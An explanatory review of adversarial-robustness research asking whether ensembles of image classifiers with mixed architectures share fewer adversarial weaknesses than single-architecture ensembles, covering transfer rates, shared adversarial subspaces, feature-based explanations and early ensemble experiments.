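# Do ensembles of different neural network architectures share fewer adversarial weaknesses than ensembles of one architecture?

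## Adversarial examples, ensembles and the question of shared weaknesses

An adversarial example is an input, most often an image, that someone has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. An ensemble combines the predictions of several models. One reason to build one is to defend against adversarial examples, since a change crafted to fool one model may not fool the others. Whether mixing architectures (the models' internal designs) strengthens this defense depends on how often the same change fools models with different architectures.

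The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013). They made changes too faint to see to photographs that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, had labelled correctly. AlexNet then labelled a set of unrelated photographs "ostrich". In a 2025 taxonomy, NIST, the United States standards agency, traces attacks of this kind on spam filters back to 2004. It still lists designing models that resist them without losing accuracy as an open problem.

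### The attacker's problem

Take an image x with correct label y, a model f, and a change δ to the pixels. The experimenter fixes a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon). This is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm, which is a rule for turning a long list of pixel changes into a single size. The usual choice is the maximum norm, under which no pixel value may move by more than ε. At a budget of 8/255, for instance, each brightness value on the scale from 0 to 255 may shift by at most 8. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attacker's problem this way:

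maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label. Szegedy and colleagues had instead chosen a wrong label first and then looked for the smallest change that produced it. The fixed budget suits ensembles better because it gives each member a definite set of perturbations that fool it on a given image. The shared adversarial subspace of two members is the overlap of their sets.

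*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes the direction that raises the loss for each pixel, then moves each pixel by ε in that direction in a single step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and, after each one, brings the image back within ε of the original.

A model's measured robustness can depend heavily on the attack. In *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021) attacked a large image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Its robust accuracy, the share of inputs still classified correctly under a stated attack and budget, was 85.2% under FGSM but zero under PGD with the same budget. A robust accuracy is therefore only an upper limit on how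 well a model resists attack. Some models show gradient masking, in which misleading gradients cause gradient-based attacks to fail even though adversarial examples exist. The best-known defence that has remained effective is adversarial training, in which the model trains on adversarial examples with their correct labels.

### Transfer, and what the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker without that access has to query the model, or attack a substitute and hope the same attack works on the original. Mahmood and colleagues, like NIST, count both methods as black-box attacks, while the survey *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) classifies querying as "gray-box".

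An adversarial example transfers when it is made on one model and also fools another. Szegedy and colleagues measured this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Digits perturbed to fool a simple linear classifier also fooled a small network with two hidden layers in 48.1% of all cases, while digits perturbed to fool the network also fooled the linear classifier in 21.1%. The perturbations made on the linear classifier were more than twice as large, which may account for part of the difference. But size alone does not explain transfer, because random noise about twice as strong as the linear classifier's perturbations fooled the two-layer network on only 5% of digits.

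A transfer rate thus depends on the direction of the attack and the size of the perturbation, and also on the denominator. Mahmood and colleagues take m images that both models classify correctly, attack the first model on each, and report the fraction of the m resulting images that the second model misclassifies. Their denominator includes images on which the attack failed against the first model. Dividing by only the successful attacks would give a different rate from the same experiment.

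A single-source attack is computed on one model and then tried on others. A joint attack is computed on all members of the ensemble together to find one input that fools them all.

### The designs, and two kinds of ensemble

A fully connected network links every pixel to every unit of its first layer, so its design doesn't encode which pixels are neighbours. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, applying the same filter at every position. This builds in two assumptions, which *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers* (2021) lists as spatial connectivity and translation equivariance. The first is that nearby pixels belong together, and the second is that when a pattern moves across the image, the same response moves with it. A residual network, or ResNet, is a convolutional network with shortcuts that add each block's input to its output, which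 makes very deep networks practical to train.

A vision transformer relies mainly on self-attention rather than on such filters. It cuts the image into square patches, 16 or 32 pixels on a side in the models that Mahmood and colleagues tested, and each layer mixes information among all the patches, using weights that it computes from the image. A patch in one corner can influence a patch in the opposite corner from the first layer on. An architecture family is a group of designs built on the same main operation. Convolutional and residual networks form one family, and vision transformers form another.

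The members of a homogeneous ensemble have the same architecture and differ only in random seed, data order or training, while the members of a heterogeneous ensemble have different architectures. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a homogeneous ensemble of twelve networks on MNIST, each trained with its own random seed. Adversarial examples designed to fool the whole ensemble gave it an error rate of 91.1%. Examples designed to fool just one member still gave the ensemble an error rate of 87.9%, so using different seeds provided almost no protection.

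Models with different architectures are often trained differently too, and training by itself affects how easily adversarial examples transfer. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that examples made on adversarially trained models transferred more readily than examples made on ordinary ones, both within an architecture family and between families. A comparison of single-architecture and mixed-architecture ensembles therefore isolates the effect of architecture only if the training stays the same.

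### How many members an attacker must fool

An ensemble combines its members' outputs into one answer, and the combination rule determines how hard the ensemble is to attack. Jonas and Evans (2020) precisely define averaging, majority vote and unanimity in *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles*.

Averaging adds up the members' scores for each class and picks the class with the highest total. If every member scores the true class highest, so does the sum, so an attacker must fool at least one member, and one may be enough. Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models*, averaged three models that had gone through different versions of adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, the ensemble's robust accuracy was 51.9%, below the 54.86% of its best member alone. Two of the members were still right on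 about two thirds of the attacked images, but the other was right on only 48.8% and shifted the sum towards the wrong class.

To fool a majority vote, an attacker must make more than half of the members predict the same wrong class (two of three, or three of five). Devvrit and colleagues got 57.4% from the same three models with voting, under the strongest attack they could devise. This result calls for some caution because a vote has no gradient and is harder to attack well.

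An ensemble that requires unanimity rejects any input on which its members disagree, so an attacker must make every member give the same wrong answer. The ensemble also rejects some ordinary inputs. When Jonas and Evans allowed rejection on MNIST, errors on unattacked digits fell to nearly zero, but the ensemble rejected 9.7% of those digits. An attacker who only wants to cause rejections needs to fool just one member.

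With random choice, the ensemble picks one member at random for each input and uses only that member's answer. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) stresses that the choice must be independent of the input, or the attacker could influence it. If all members are equally likely to be picked, an input that fools k of n members succeeds with probability k/n. Each additional member fooled therefore raises the attacker's chance of success, but success is certain only if all members are fooled. Expected accuracy is the average of the members' accuracies, which is why *ATHENA* (2020), a framework for building defences out of many weak ones, treats random choice as a baseline.

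### Why different designs might fail differently

The case for heterogeneous ensembles rests on an explanation of why attacks transfer between models. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) define a feature as any function of the input, and call it useful if it correlates with the correct label. A useful feature is non-robust if a small perturbation can destroy or reverse that correlation. In their main experiment, they perturbed training images slightly so that a standard model assigned each one to a different class, relabelled each image with that class, and trained a new model on the result. Every label looked wrong to a person, but the new model did well on ordinary test images, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that predict the label. Two models trained on similar data are likely to learn similar non-robust features,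 and a perturbation that manipulates those features will then fool both.

The hypothesis follows if a network's architecture influences which patterns it learns. A convolutional network and a vision transformer would then depend on partly different features, and their adversarial subspaces would overlap less than those of two convolutional networks. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) showed that models can avoid sharing weaknesses in at least one case. They built a variant of MNIST on which adversarial examples failed to transfer between a linear and a quadratic model, though both were vulnerable. But they also note that two adversarial subspaces are more likely to intersect when they span more independent directions, which makes shared weaknesses harder to avoid.

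The account itself gives a second reason for doubt. If non-robust features belong to the data, every architecture trained on those data has access to them, and ordinary training rewards a model for using any signal that predicts the label. An architecture's built-in assumptions would have to be strong enough to stop it from using signals that other architectures use. Theory does not settle whether they are that strong, so the question has to be tested by experiment.

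### Small overlap is not empty overlap

Suppose the budget allows exactly 100 perturbations of an image, of which 30 fool member A and 30 fool member B. If the two sets are independent, about 100 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 fool both. An attacker who knows only A and picks at random among the 30 that fool it has about a 9 in 30 chance of also fooling B. An attacker who can search both members needs to find only one of the nine. The table varies the overlap and keeps everything else fixed.

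| Perturbations that fool both A and B | Transfer rate from A to B, as a share of the 30 that fool A | Does a joint attack exist? |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100% | Yes |
| 9 | 30% | Yes |
| 3 | 10% | Yes |
| 1 | 3% | Yes |
| 0 | 0% | No |

The last row will hardly ever occur by chance, since two sets of 30 drawn at random from 100 have nothing in common only about twice in a million draws. Extra members help in this toy case, as five independent members would share only 0.24 perturbations on average. But a CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and moving each of them to the top or bottom of its permitted range already gives 2 to the power of 3,072 perturbations. This count is only an illustration, because the fraction that fools a real network is surely far below 30%, as random noise seldom works. Still, it suggests that independence between designs would not be enough to rule out a joint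 attack. The perturbations that fool one design would have to be systematically harmless to another.

For two members and random choice, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, proved exactly how much an empty overlap is worth. Let η₁ and η₂ be the shares of inputs on which an attacker can fool the first and the second member. Let P be the share on which the attacker can fool either one but no single perturbation fools both. With an even draw between the members, the best possible attack succeeds at a rate of

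½ (η₁ + η₂ − P)

and the ensemble beats its better member only if P is larger than the difference between η₁ and η₂. If an attacker can always fool each member separately, both η₁ and η₂ equal 1. The success rate is then one half if the overlap is always empty, and 1 if it never is. An overlap of one perturbation does the same damage as an overlap of thirty. Dbouk and Shanbhag add that P is very hard to make large in practice, because perturbations transfer.

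How often a single-source attack transfers is therefore a separate question from whether a joint attack exists. The transfer rate matters most when the attacker lacks access to some of the ensemble's members, and a low rate is a real obstacle to that attacker. It is weak evidence of how well the ensemble would resist an attacker who has access to all of them.

Neither question is easy to answer by measurement. Low transfer can come from a weak attack. *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers* tested this possibility by attacking a vision transformer's intermediate layers along with its final output, and the resulting examples transferred well to other types of model. A joint attack can also fail because the search missed a shared weakness. Only a mathematical certificate can show that no perturbation within the budget works, and certificates require heavy computation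 for large networks. Jonas and Evans obtained them for 78.1% of MNIST test digits with an averaging ensemble of two models, against 72.7% with a single model. They trained the ensemble's members to resist different mistakes and left differences of architecture to later work.

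## Measuring the directions that fool two models at once

In 2017, Tramèr and colleagues measured the dimension of a shared adversarial subspace by counting orthogonal directions. They looked for perturbations that each fool a model within the allowed perturbation size and are all at right angles to one another, so that none is a combination of the others. Counting every successful perturbation would be a poor measure of the subspace's size, because almost any perturbation close to a successful one also succeeds. The 2017 measurements come from small networks and simple data, but the formula behind them extends to ensembles of any size.

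### Counting directions for one model

Let g be the gradient of the loss at an image x, meaning the list of rates at which the loss rises with each pixel. A first-order approximation treats the loss around the image as a flat slope, so that a perturbation r changes it by the dot product of g and r:

L(x + r, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g · r

Suppose the model misclassifies the image once its loss has risen by γ (gamma), and let the budget ε limit the Euclidean norm of r, its ordinary straight-line length. A perturbation of full length straight along the gradient raises the loss by ε‖g‖, the most that the budget allows. A perturbation at an angle to the gradient achieves only a fraction of this, equal to the cosine of the angle. It fools the model if that cosine is at least

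α = γ / (ε‖g‖)

which is the required increase as a share of the largest possible one. The paper prints this fraction upside down, and its verbal summary has the same slip, with more directions at a higher γ and fewer at a larger budget. The formula above must be the intended one, since the lemma needs α to lie between 0 and 1.

The lemma gives the largest number of orthogonal directions that all fool the model:

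k = ⌊1/α²⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down, and k cannot exceed the number of pixel values. The proof is short. By Pythagoras, the squared components of g along any set of orthogonal directions add up to at most ‖g‖². Each successful direction accounts for at least α²‖g‖², so there is room for at most 1/α² of them. To reach that number, the attacker turns a set of k orthogonal directions until the gradient leans equally on all of them. Each then has a cosine of 1/√k with the gradient, which is just enough.

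If α is 0.2, the attacker has 25 directions. Each is about 78 degrees from the gradient, nearly perpendicular to it, yet still works as an attack. Doubling the budget halves α and raises the count to 100, so a count of adversarial directions means little unless the budget is also given.

### Two pairs of small networks

Tramèr and colleagues built such a set of directions on a source model, kept those that fooled it, and tested them on a target model. The images were MNIST digits, with 784 pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, and perturbations were limited to a Euclidean length of 5. One pair of models was fully connected, with the source shallower than the target, and the other was convolutional, with different layers in each network.

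| Average result on MNIST | Fully connected pair | Convolutional pair |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal directions that fool the source | 44.28 | 15.18 |
| Of these, directions that also fool the target | 24.87 | 2.24 |
| Random points in the subspace that fool the source | 99% | 80% |
| Random points in the subspace that fool the target | 89% | 63% |

About 56% of the source's directions carried over in the fully connected pair, but only 15% in the convolutional pair. The last row makes the second result look less reassuring. With barely two directions in common, random points in the subspace still fooled the convolutional target 63% of the time. The lemma suggests why. An equal mixture of all k directions is the gradient direction itself, so a mixture with positive weights can lean on the gradient more strongly than any single direction in it. The convolutional pair was in fact quite vulnerable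 to a single step along the source's gradient, which transferred in 68% of cases. (The denominator here is the images that both models classified correctly and on which the attack fooled the source.)

The count also depends on the search method. On the fully connected networks, a method that solved a series of convex optimisation problems found only 2.58 directions on the source and 0.45 that transferred. On a malware-detection task, where a perturbation switches program features on or off, a third method found 42 independent perturbations, of which 22 transferred. So the best-known number from this work, a shared subspace of about 25 dimensions, comes from one pair of networks, one dataset, one budget and one search method. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) still cites it as a general property of transferable adversarial examples.

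The counts should also be read with care because the attacker chose the directions using only the source model. Suppose both models have gradients of the same length and need the same rise in loss, and let c be the cosine between the gradients. To first order, the source's k directions then give the target, on average, only c times the rise it needs. An attacker who used both gradients would choose better directions, so the figures of 24.87 and 2.24 measure how well a single-source attack transfers and probably understate how many directions a joint attack could find.

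We also can't learn much about architecture from these counts, because both pairs mixed designs and Tramèr and colleagues did not repeat the count on two networks of one design with different seeds. The convolutional pair may share fewer directions because convolutional networks of different shapes learn more distinct functions, or because its source model was harder to fool.

### How far apart the boundaries lie

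Tramèr and colleagues also measured the distance between different models' decision boundaries, the sets of inputs at which each model's answer changes. From each test image, they moved along a line until one model changed its answer, then noted where on that line a second model did. They compared a logistic regression (a simple linear classifier), a support vector machine (which separates classes by as wide a margin as possible) and a fully connected neural network. Some lines led towards the nearest test image of another class, and others towards an adversarial example or a random input.

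For most pairs of models and most directions, the two models' boundaries were closer to each other than to the image. For example, moving toward the nearest image of another class changed the logistic regression's answer after a distance of about 4, and the other two models changed theirs within 1 of that point. But the gaps between boundaries were much larger along adversarial directions computed from the support vector machine, which the researchers attributed to its training as a set of separate one-class-against-the-rest problems.

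In the adversarial direction, the decision boundaries of two neural networks were 0.32 apart on average, or 0.63 when the target had undergone an early form of adversarial training. The source changed its answer after a perturbation of 1.64 on average, so a perturbation of about 2.3 would typically have crossed both boundaries, even with the adversarially trained target. That is well below the budget of 5. With a budget close to 1.7, many of these attacks would probably have failed to transfer, so the high transfer in this experiment partly reflects the large budget.

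The same researchers showed that two models' boundaries need not be close, using the altered MNIST on which transfer fails. They took only 3s and 7s, on which attacks of length 4 transferred between a linear and a quadratic model at a rate above 60%. They then changed two pixels at the centre of each image, giving them opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7. Neither pixel alone predicts the class, so a linear model cannot use them, but their product predicts it perfectly and a quadratic model can compute that product. After training on the altered digits, the linear model still failed on ordinary gradient attacks, and the quadratic model failed when the signs at the centre changed.

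Even in a dataset built to prevent transfer, an attacker could fool both models by adding the two perturbations together. If the perturbations are orthogonal and have lengths a and b, their sum has length √(a² + b²), so the attacker needs a perturbation at most 41% longer than the longer of the two.

### Extending the count to an ensemble

The same reasoning gives a count for any two models. This is a first-order calculation made here, not a result of Tramèr and colleagues. Take two models whose gradients g₁ and g₂ have the same length ‖g‖, with a cosine of c between them, and let both need the same rise in loss. A unit direction that fools both has a dot product of at least α‖g‖ with each gradient, and so at least 2α‖g‖ with their sum. The squared length of the sum is 2(1 + c)‖g‖². Applying Pythagoras as before leaves room for at most

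k = ⌊(1 + c) / (2α²)⌋

orthogonal directions. The attacker can reach this number by using only directions at right angles to g₁ − g₂, since these raise the loss of both models equally. The sum g₁ + g₂ lies among them, so the earlier construction works again.

A single-source attack, by contrast, takes a full step along g₁. This achieves a fraction c of the largest possible rise on the second model, so the attack transfers only if c is at least α. The table compares the two for α = 0.2, where each model alone has 25 directions.

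| Cosine between the gradients | Angle | Does a step along the first gradient fool the second model? | Orthogonal directions that fool both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | Yes | 25 |
| 0.5 | 60° | Yes | 18 |
| 0.2 | 78° | Just | 15 |
| 0 | 90° | No | 12 |
| −0.5 | 120° | No | 6 |
| −0.9 | 154° | No | 1 |
| −1 | 180° | No | 0 |

When the gradients are orthogonal, a single-source attack has no effect on the second model, but a joint attack can still use 12 shared directions. The last of these disappears only when the cosine between the gradients falls below −0.92. The two models would have to respond to pixels in almost exactly opposite ways, which is a much stricter condition than relying on unrelated patterns.

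With M members whose gradients are all orthogonal to one another, the count of directions that fool every member is

k = ⌊1 / (Mα²)⌋

At α = 0.2, that means 8 directions for three members, 2 for ten, and none once there are 26. The attacker can bring the count back to 25 by multiplying the budget ε by √M, which divides α by √M. This takes 41% more budget for two members and a little over three times as much for ten. These figures apply when the attacker must fool every member, as under a unanimity rule. An ensemble that averages its members' scores may be fooled with a smaller budget.

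The calculation is limited because real losses are curved, members with different architectures rarely have gradients of equal length, and most later experiments use the maximum norm, for which Tramèr and colleagues left the corresponding count as an open problem. The maximum norm can also make the attack easier. If two members depend on entirely separate pixels, as the linear and quadratic models roughly did, perturbing both sets uses no more of the allowed perturbation under that norm than perturbing one.

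Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, dropped the flat-slope assumption and searched for the boundary itself. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they found the shortest perturbation that changed a residual network's answer, then the shortest one orthogonal to it, and so on up to 50. The distance to the boundary rose slowly and smoothly along the sequence. It also stayed fairly short in most of the random directions they sampled between these axes. In an ordinarily trained network, the perturbations became noticeable to the eye only after the fiftieth. So the large adversarial subspaces of 2017 were not an artefact of tiny networks or of the first-order approximation.

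Paiton and colleagues also found that the training method changed distances and curvature much more than the architecture did. They mainly compared two residual networks, though, so this is weak evidence about how a convolutional network differs from a vision transformer. They also did not test one network's directions on another.

### Measuring the cone of shared directions

Adam and Speciel (2020), in *Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks*, proposed a measure for whole ensembles, the gradient diversity rating. They start from each member's confidence in the correct class. Half of all directions lower a given member's confidence, namely those that point away from its gradient. The directions that lower every member's confidence at once form a cone, and the rating is the share of all directions that fall inside it, averaged over images. A lower rating means a more diverse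 ensemble. For two members with an angle of θ between their gradients, the share is

(π − θ) / 2π

with θ in radians. It is one half for identical gradients, one quarter for orthogonal ones and zero for opposite ones. With five or more members an exact calculation is hard, and Adam and Speciel suggest sampling random directions instead.

They expect independently trained models to have roughly orthogonal gradients, which would give M such models a rating near 1/2ᴹ. If so, an ensemble of one architecture already gets most of the available diversity from its random seeds, and mixing architectures would add little on this measure. But gradients with a cosine of 0.2 are 78 degrees apart, which could be called roughly orthogonal, and the table above shows that a single-source attack can already transfer between such models. This may explain why twelve networks with different seeds shared so many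 weaknesses in the early MNIST experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues.

The rating also overstates the value of extra members, because it counts every direction that lowers the members' confidence, however slightly. In a CIFAR-10 image of 3,072 numbers, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with a given gradient, a tenth of what an attack needs at α = 0.2. Nearly all directions in the cone are therefore harmless. As an ensemble grows from one member to ten with orthogonal gradients, the rating falls from one half to about one thousandth, while the number of orthogonal directions that fool every member falls from 25 to 2.

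The rating carries some information as a relative measure. Adam and Speciel trained five ensembles of three networks on MNIST and five on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images. For some ensembles, they used a training penalty to push the members' gradients apart. They then swapped members between ensembles to get a range of ratings. Fewer attacks tended to make all three members give the same wrong answer in ensembles with lower ratings. At larger attack budgets, PGD often succeeded regardless of the rating.

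Adam and Speciel warn against ranking ensembles by this number alone. Three copies of one adversarially trained model get the worst possible rating, one half, but may resist attacks better than three ordinary models rated at one eighth. An ensemble whose members each always predict their own fixed class gets the best possible rating, zero, but is useless.

### Do 264 attacks share a small space?

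Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) ran a larger test in *PUBDEF*, which proposes a defence against attackers who rely on publicly available models. They collected 24 public image classifiers for each of three datasets, including convolutional networks and vision transformers, and applied 11 attack algorithms to each classifier. This gave 264 single-source attacks per dataset. They then trained a new model to resist PGD examples made on four of the public CIFAR-10 models. Its robust accuracy was 90.3% on those attacks and 88.6% on the most damaging of all 264. On ImageNet, the drop was bigger, from 70.6% to 63.0%.

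Such good generalisation led them to suspect that the 264 perturbations of an image occupy a small common subspace. They checked this on CIFAR-10, first by measuring the average cosine between perturbations. It was 0.23 or 0.24 for perturbations made on adversarially trained models, depending on the norm used in training, but only 0.04 for those made on normally trained models. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the few directions that account for most of the variation in a set. For three randomly chosen images, about 15 directions covered 90% of the variation among perturbations from models adversarially trained with either norm. The perturbations from normally trained models clustered least.

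The evidence for a small common space is decent for adversarially trained models and weak for ordinary ones. Even the figure of 15 needs some discounting, because the four source models in each of those groups gave only 44 perturbations per image, which could span at most 44 dimensions. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found the same split with a different measure of similarity. Adversarial sensitivity was nearly unrelated between ordinary classifiers but consistently similar between adversarially trained ones, even when their architectures differed.

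Even a cosine of 0.04 can be enough agreement for a joint attack. If every pair of gradients in an ensemble has the same cosine c, the first-order count becomes (1 + (M − 1)c) / (Mα²), rounded down. With c = 0.04 and α = 0.2, this equals 1 + 24/M before rounding, so at least one direction fools every member, whatever the ensemble's size. This is only a rough guide, because cosines between finished perturbations may not match cosines between gradients.

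Sitawarin and colleagues also considered several kinds of diversity, including architecture, when choosing the four source models, and found that the training procedure made the largest difference. They chose one model with ordinary training, two with adversarial training under different norms, and one trained to withstand image corruptions such as noise. Leaving out the corruption-trained model lowered robust accuracy by 31.7 percentage points, while leaving out the ordinary one lowered it by 5.2. The finished defence had learned to resist the directions that the public models had in common, but it remained vulnerable in others, and a white-box PGD attack with enough steps reduced its robust accuracy to zero.

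### Why different designs share directions

An architecture can shrink the shared subspace only by changing the function the network learns. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) points out that two networks whose outputs match on every input have exactly the same adversarial examples, however different their internal workings. It remains to be explained why different architectures trained on the same images learn such similar functions around those images.

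Different architectures may share adversarial weaknesses partly because of the data. Tramèr and colleagues tested this with a perturbation that they computed without using any model. They took the difference between the average 3 and the average 7 and shifted each digit a distance of 4 towards the other class. People could still read the digits, but shifting them along this one direction made all four model designs less accurate, and how much depended on the design. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 51% for a quadratic model, and from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network. The convolutional network lost the least, falling from 99.9% to 76%.

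Ilyas and colleagues generalise this idea in the leading explanation, which is based on non-robust, or fragile, features. In the hardest version of their relabelling experiment, they chose the new labels by a fixed scheme, so that the features a person could see were consistently matched with the wrong class. The new model still classified 43.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 10% by chance.

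They then used such images, made with a ResNet-50, to train five architectures. The architectures that learned most from the images were also the ones to which the ResNet-50's adversarial examples transferred most often. This supports the explanation, but heterogeneous ensembles may still share fewer weaknesses, because architectures evidently differ in how readily they learn another network's fragile features. The experiment covered only five architectures and predates vision transformers.

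Some adversarial examples don't fit this account. Ilyas and colleagues themselves cite examples, built by Preetum Nakkiran, that don't transfer and that teach a new model nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes reliance on fragile features from a loss that changes sharply around the image. It uses transfer to networks with other random seeds to tell how much an attack relies on fragile features. On this view, some weaknesses are specific to one network, and an ensemble has a much better chance against those than against weaknesses that come from the data.

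A newer proposal is that superposition contributes to adversarial vulnerability. A network often represents more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so it must encode them in overlapping directions, and changing one concept disturbs others. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) found evidence for this in toy models and a small residual network. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, connected superposition to transfer. They trained toy networks with different seeds on artificial data and varied how strongly the inputs were correlated. With uncorrelated inputs, each network arranged its features differently and only 5% of attacks transferred. Strong correlations led every network to nearly the same arrangement, and transfer rose to 98%. In vision transformers trained on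 real images, the pattern of overlap between classes was also similar across seeds. The transfer experiment compared seeds, not architectures, so it supports the role of the data but doesn't show how much changing the architecture would alter the arrangement.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) make the strongest challenge to Ilyas and colleagues in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They accept that supervised networks share fragile features but deny that these features belong to the data itself. They reasoned that a truly useful feature should help under any way of learning from images, so they compared ordinary supervised training with three methods that learn without labels: matching altered copies of the same image (contrastive learning), filling in hidden patches, and removing noise. For each method, they trained on images that contained only fragile features or only robust ones,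 and compared the accuracy with that from training on normal CIFAR-10 images. In the worst of the four cases, the robust features preserved 79% of the normal accuracy and the fragile ones 31%. Li and colleagues conclude that fragile features are shortcuts particular to a training method.

They also tested what this implies for transfer. Adversarial examples transferred well among three supervised convolutional networks of different designs (a ResNet-50, a DenseNet-121 and an Inception-v3), but poorly between a supervised ResNet-50 and a ResNet-50 trained by contrastive learning. This is their cleanest comparison because others, such as the one with the noise-removal method, also changed the kind of network. It suggests that ensemble members with the same architecture but different training objectives can share fewer weaknesses than members with different architectures and the same objective.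 But each attack was built against a single model, and by the first-order count above, an attack on both models at once would keep about half of its directions even if their gradients had nothing in common.

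## First comparisons: ensembles of slightly different convolutional networks

*Ensemble Methods as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks* (Strauss, Hanselmann and colleagues, 2018) reports one of the earliest direct tests of mixing architectures. It compared ensembles of ten small convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with each ensemble averaging its members' output probabilities. In one ensemble, all members had the same architecture and differed only in their random starting weights. In another, some members had extra filters and others had an extra convolutional layer. Two further ensembles varied the training data instead. In the first, each member trained on its own random resample of the images, which leaves out about 37% of them and repeats others. In the second, the members trained on images with a little random noise added.

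To attack a whole ensemble, the researchers averaged the gradients of all ten members and used the result to change the pixels. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the one-step attack (FGSM) could change each pixel by up to 0.03 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on MNIST. The iterated attack took eight smaller steps, with limits of 0.02 on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 on MNIST.

| Accuracy under attack on the averaged gradient | Different seeds | Different layers or filters | Resampled training data | Noisy training data |
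|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one step | 33.0% | 31.4% | 35.7% | 47.1% |
| CIFAR-10, iterated | 68.3% | 67.7% | 71.7% | 72.8% |
| MNIST, one step | 45.2% | 46.1% | 57.2% | 70.4% |
| MNIST, iterated | 88.8% | 90.8% | 92.3% | 97.7% |

Mixing the designs gained almost nothing. On CIFAR-10 the mixed ensemble did slightly worse than the homogeneous one under both attacks, and on MNIST it did slightly better. Strauss and colleagues give no margins of error, and retraining the same ten networks could plausibly change the figures by as much as these differences. The MNIST result slightly favours mixing, because the mixed networks were individually weaker under the one-step attack (35.2% against 37.9%) but made a marginally stronger ensemble.

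Varying the data helped more, though adding noise did so partly by making each network harder to fool. A single CIFAR-10 network trained on noisy images scored 29.7% under the one-step attack, compared with 17.8% for an ordinary one. Noise also reduced accuracy on unattacked CIFAR-10 images, where the noisy ensemble scored 76.9% and the ensemble of different seeds scored 84.5%. Resampling is better evidence that diversity helps, because on MNIST it improved a single network by less than 3 points under the one-step attack but improved the ensemble by 12.

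Strauss and colleagues also report that the resampled ensemble beat adversarial training, by 35.7% to 17.8% under the one-step attack on CIFAR-10. However, their adversarially trained network scored no higher than the ordinary one, so the adversarial training may have failed, which would make the comparison unfair.

### A joint attack that did less damage than a single-source attack

The same experiments included attacks computed on one member. With the one-step attack, this did less damage than averaging all ten members' gradients, as one would expect. With the iterated attack, it did more damage for every kind of ensemble on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, attacking one member cut the homogeneous ensemble's accuracy to 52.3%, while attacking all ten left it at 68.3%. For the mixed ensemble, the figures were 52.6% and 67.7%.

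An attacker who knows all ten members can choose to attack only one, so the homogeneous ensemble's robust accuracy at this budget was at most 52.3%. The 68.3% figure is higher because the joint attack failed to find perturbations known to exist. Such failures were common at the time. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine published defences and found that seven relied on a form of gradient masking.

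Strauss and colleagues suggest that the members' gradients pointed towards different solutions and interfered with each other. The attack's step size would have made this worse, because eight steps of 0.0025 add up to exactly the CIFAR-10 budget of 0.02. A pixel reached its limit only if all eight steps changed it in the same direction, and a single reversal left it at three quarters of the permitted change. The smaller budget also helps to explain why the iterated attack looks so much milder than the one-step attack in the table.

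The one-step results are probably more informative for comparing the ensembles, but a single step is a weak attack. The experiment does show that a few extra filters or layers gave no visible advantage under any of the attacks tried.

### Which changes reduce transfer

Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020), in *TREND*, tested a wider range of differences between networks and used the results to choose ensemble members. Their transfer rate is the share of adversarial examples fooling one network that also fool another, counting only images that both networks classify correctly.

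Ravikumar and colleagues first varied the random seed, training ten copies each of several designs. Under PGD with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, 89.9% of the adversarial examples made on one ResNet-18 also fooled another. For VGG-11, an older convolutional design without shortcuts, the rate was 58.6%. Both rates barely changed from one pair of seeds to the next, and they conclude that initialization has no significant effect on transfer. But this result shows only that no seed was much better than any other. About 41% of the attacks on one VGG-11 still failed on another.

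Transfer depended far more on the attack than on the seed. The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for a very small perturbation that fools the source network, and in its basic form only 3.9% of its examples transferred between the same ResNet-18s. Its perturbations were about an eighth as long as PGD's and stopped just past the source's decision boundary, so even a small gap between two networks' boundaries was enough to prevent transfer.

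Changing the architecture reduced transfer, but unevenly. Attacks made on VGG networks fooled ResNets more often than attacks made on ResNets fooled VGG networks, and ResNets were the easiest to fool overall. A defender who measures transfer only from ResNets to VGG networks will overestimate the protection.

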